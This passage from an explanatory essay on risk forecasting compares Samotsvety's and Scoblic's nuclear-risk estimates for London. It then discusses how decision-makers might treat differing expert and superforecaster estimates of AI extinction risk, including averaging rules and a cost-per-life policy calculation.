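| Russia and NATO have a nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| If so, that person dies | 78% | 78% |
| All of these | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's total is about 15 times Samotsvety's. They differ most on whether a nuclear war would spread to London. Scoblic pointed out that Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres, and that strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could contain a nuclear exchange. With so little evidence, he thought 50% was a reasonable starting point, and his own estimate was higher.

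Samotsvety replied that ignorance doesn't have to mean 50%, because someone who knows nothing about four possible outcomes, from a single accident to an attack on London, should give each 25%. Scoblic and Josh Rosenberg, who edited the critique, answered that this depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Listing five ways for a war to stay small and one way for it to spread would make escalation look unlikely before anyone considered the evidence. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because they also must choose a starting point without a base rate.

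Scoblic, the specialist, was most useful on the facts. Samotsvety had partly justified its low starting estimate with "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, and linked to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Scoblic noted that the hotline dates from 1963, during the Cold War. Samotsvety thought he knew the countries and weapons involved well but was weaker at turning that knowledge into probabilities.

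Samotsvety argued that two corrections would account for most of the gap. Its readers were unusually ready to leave London, which cut Scoblic's figure by a factor of about three. Scoblic had also started from a published estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia, which was the plain average of several forecasts. The geometric mean of their odds was 0.13%, and Samotsvety thought this difference could explain another factor of 1.5 to 3. Even with both corrections, Scoblic's total would be roughly two to four times Samotsvety's, and the disagreement about escalation would remain.

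Samotsvety's total depended just as much on how it combined the forecasts. It dropped the highest and lowest before taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gave a risk of death of 24 in a million. With all eight forecasts included, the estimate was 3.1 in a million, because one forecaster had put the risk at one in ten billion.

Later events haven't shown who was right. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), Metaculus's professional forecasters gave a 0.35% chance of full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022. That October, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Neither event happened. But Samotsvety's March forecast implied a 99.2% chance of a year without a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, and Scoblic's implied 98.75%, so a year without one is almost no evidence for either forecast.

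The disagreement still mattered for some decisions. Samotsvety calculated that someone with 50 years left to live would lose about 10 hours of life, on average, by spending a month in London, and didn't recommend leaving. On the same assumptions, Scoblic's estimate comes to about 160 hours, or almost a week. On either estimate, someone who would lose a month's income by leaving should stay, but someone who could work just as well from Wales might leave if they believed Scoblic.

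### Whether to use the numbers at all

Even supporters of probabilistic forecasting can find such risks too uncertain to estimate. Scoblic quotes one of them, James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and says he can't estimate even the order of magnitude of the probability of nuclear use.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory from which to estimate the risk. Estimates in the 2022 tournament also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

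Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government restricting what people can do with AI has to justify this to those who lose out, and that forecasters' good records don't explain why the risk is high. This is a strong objection to basing a restrictive law on a probability given without reasons, but a weaker one when the reasons are published. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for its transparency, and they accept governments using forecasts of nearer, more measurable events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

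Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast, though a vaguer one. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, thinks numbers are most useful for showing what would change someone's mind. If one person puts AI extinction at one in a million and another at 10%, and an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day, the first might raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second might raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they had expected something like it. The two can learn more by comparing those reactions than by repeating their original numbers.

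In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) is more sceptical about what people use these probabilities for. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will end in disaster.) Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by setting a deadline and waiting to see what happened, which doesn't work for human extinction. Harford thinks people often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and he doubts that swapping estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

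He also gives an example of a forecast that could have been accurate but useless. A maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't seriously consider whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A client who buys only a probability of extinction could make the same mistake. Good Judgment's step-by-step review of Carlsmith's argument is less open to this criticism, because it at least showed where forecasters expected things to go wrong.

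### What to do with 0.4% and 3%

A decision-maker might simply choose one group's forecasts. Clancy (2024) faced this choice in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which studies whether philanthropists should try to speed up science. Science makes people richer and healthier, but speeding it up could also bring forward engineered pandemics. For his model, Clancy took forecasts of that danger from the 2022 tournament, where the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did.

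Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. He considers the tournament the gold standard for such risks because it gathered many people with forecasting records, exposed them to relevant expertise and rewarded them for accuracy. Those are good reasons to prefer the tournament to an ordinary survey, but they do little to favor the superforecasters over the experts, who went through the same process.

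Eli Lifland would instead listen first to people with excellent judgment who have studied AI risk at length. But he ranks AI experts who haven't spent much time on the risk below superforecasters, so his ranking doesn't support the 3%.

Averaging the two numbers avoids choosing a side, but the answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.7% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on superforecasters | 0.9% |
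| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with a power of 2.5 | 0.001% |

The plain average is the best choice for someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. Weighting is better for someone with a reason to trust one group more. Extremising makes no sense here, since it produces a probability hundreds of times lower than either group's. Pooling everyone's forecasts and taking the median isn't much better, because the result would depend on how many people the organisers happened to recruit from each group.

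Karger's more basic objection to averaging is that the truth may not lie between the two numbers. Both groups could be far too high, since people may be unable to tell one in a million from 1%, or both could be too low. He recommends reporting the two forecasts separately and checking whether the decision would be different at 0.3% than at 3%. The disagreement matters for that decision only if the choice changes, in which case the decision-maker should be less confident in it.

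In Clancy's model of whether faster science is worth the dangers it brings, the choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts mattered a lot, but only once he included extinction. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but not end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile unless the new dangers killed more than about an extra 0.15% of the population each year, and both groups' forecasts were well below that. When he included extinction and used the experts' numbers, faster science came out as harmful in one version of the model if the long-run future was worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that to give the same result.

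The same check works for AI. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would spend up to $10 million to save a life. With eight billion people alive, the policy would save an expected 3.2 million lives if the risk is 0.4% and 24 million if it's 3%.

| Cost of the policy | Cost per life at 0.4% | Cost per life at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3,100 | $420 |
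| $100 trillion | $31 million | $4.2 million |

The $10 billion policy, perhaps a research programme, is worth far more than it costs on either forecast. The $100 trillion policy, perhaps a long halt to AI development, is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1.25%. That threshold falls between the geometric mean of the odds and the plain average, so if a government averaged the two forecasts, its decision would depend on which averaging formula it used.

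Even the cheap policy would exceed the limit if both groups' estimates of the risk were far too high. At a risk of one in a million, it would cost $12.5 million per life saved. The assumption that it would cut the risk by a tenth is also a forecast, and probably a harder one than forecasting the risk itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid these calculations by choosing policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. One of their readers replied that governments should also check that the policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.
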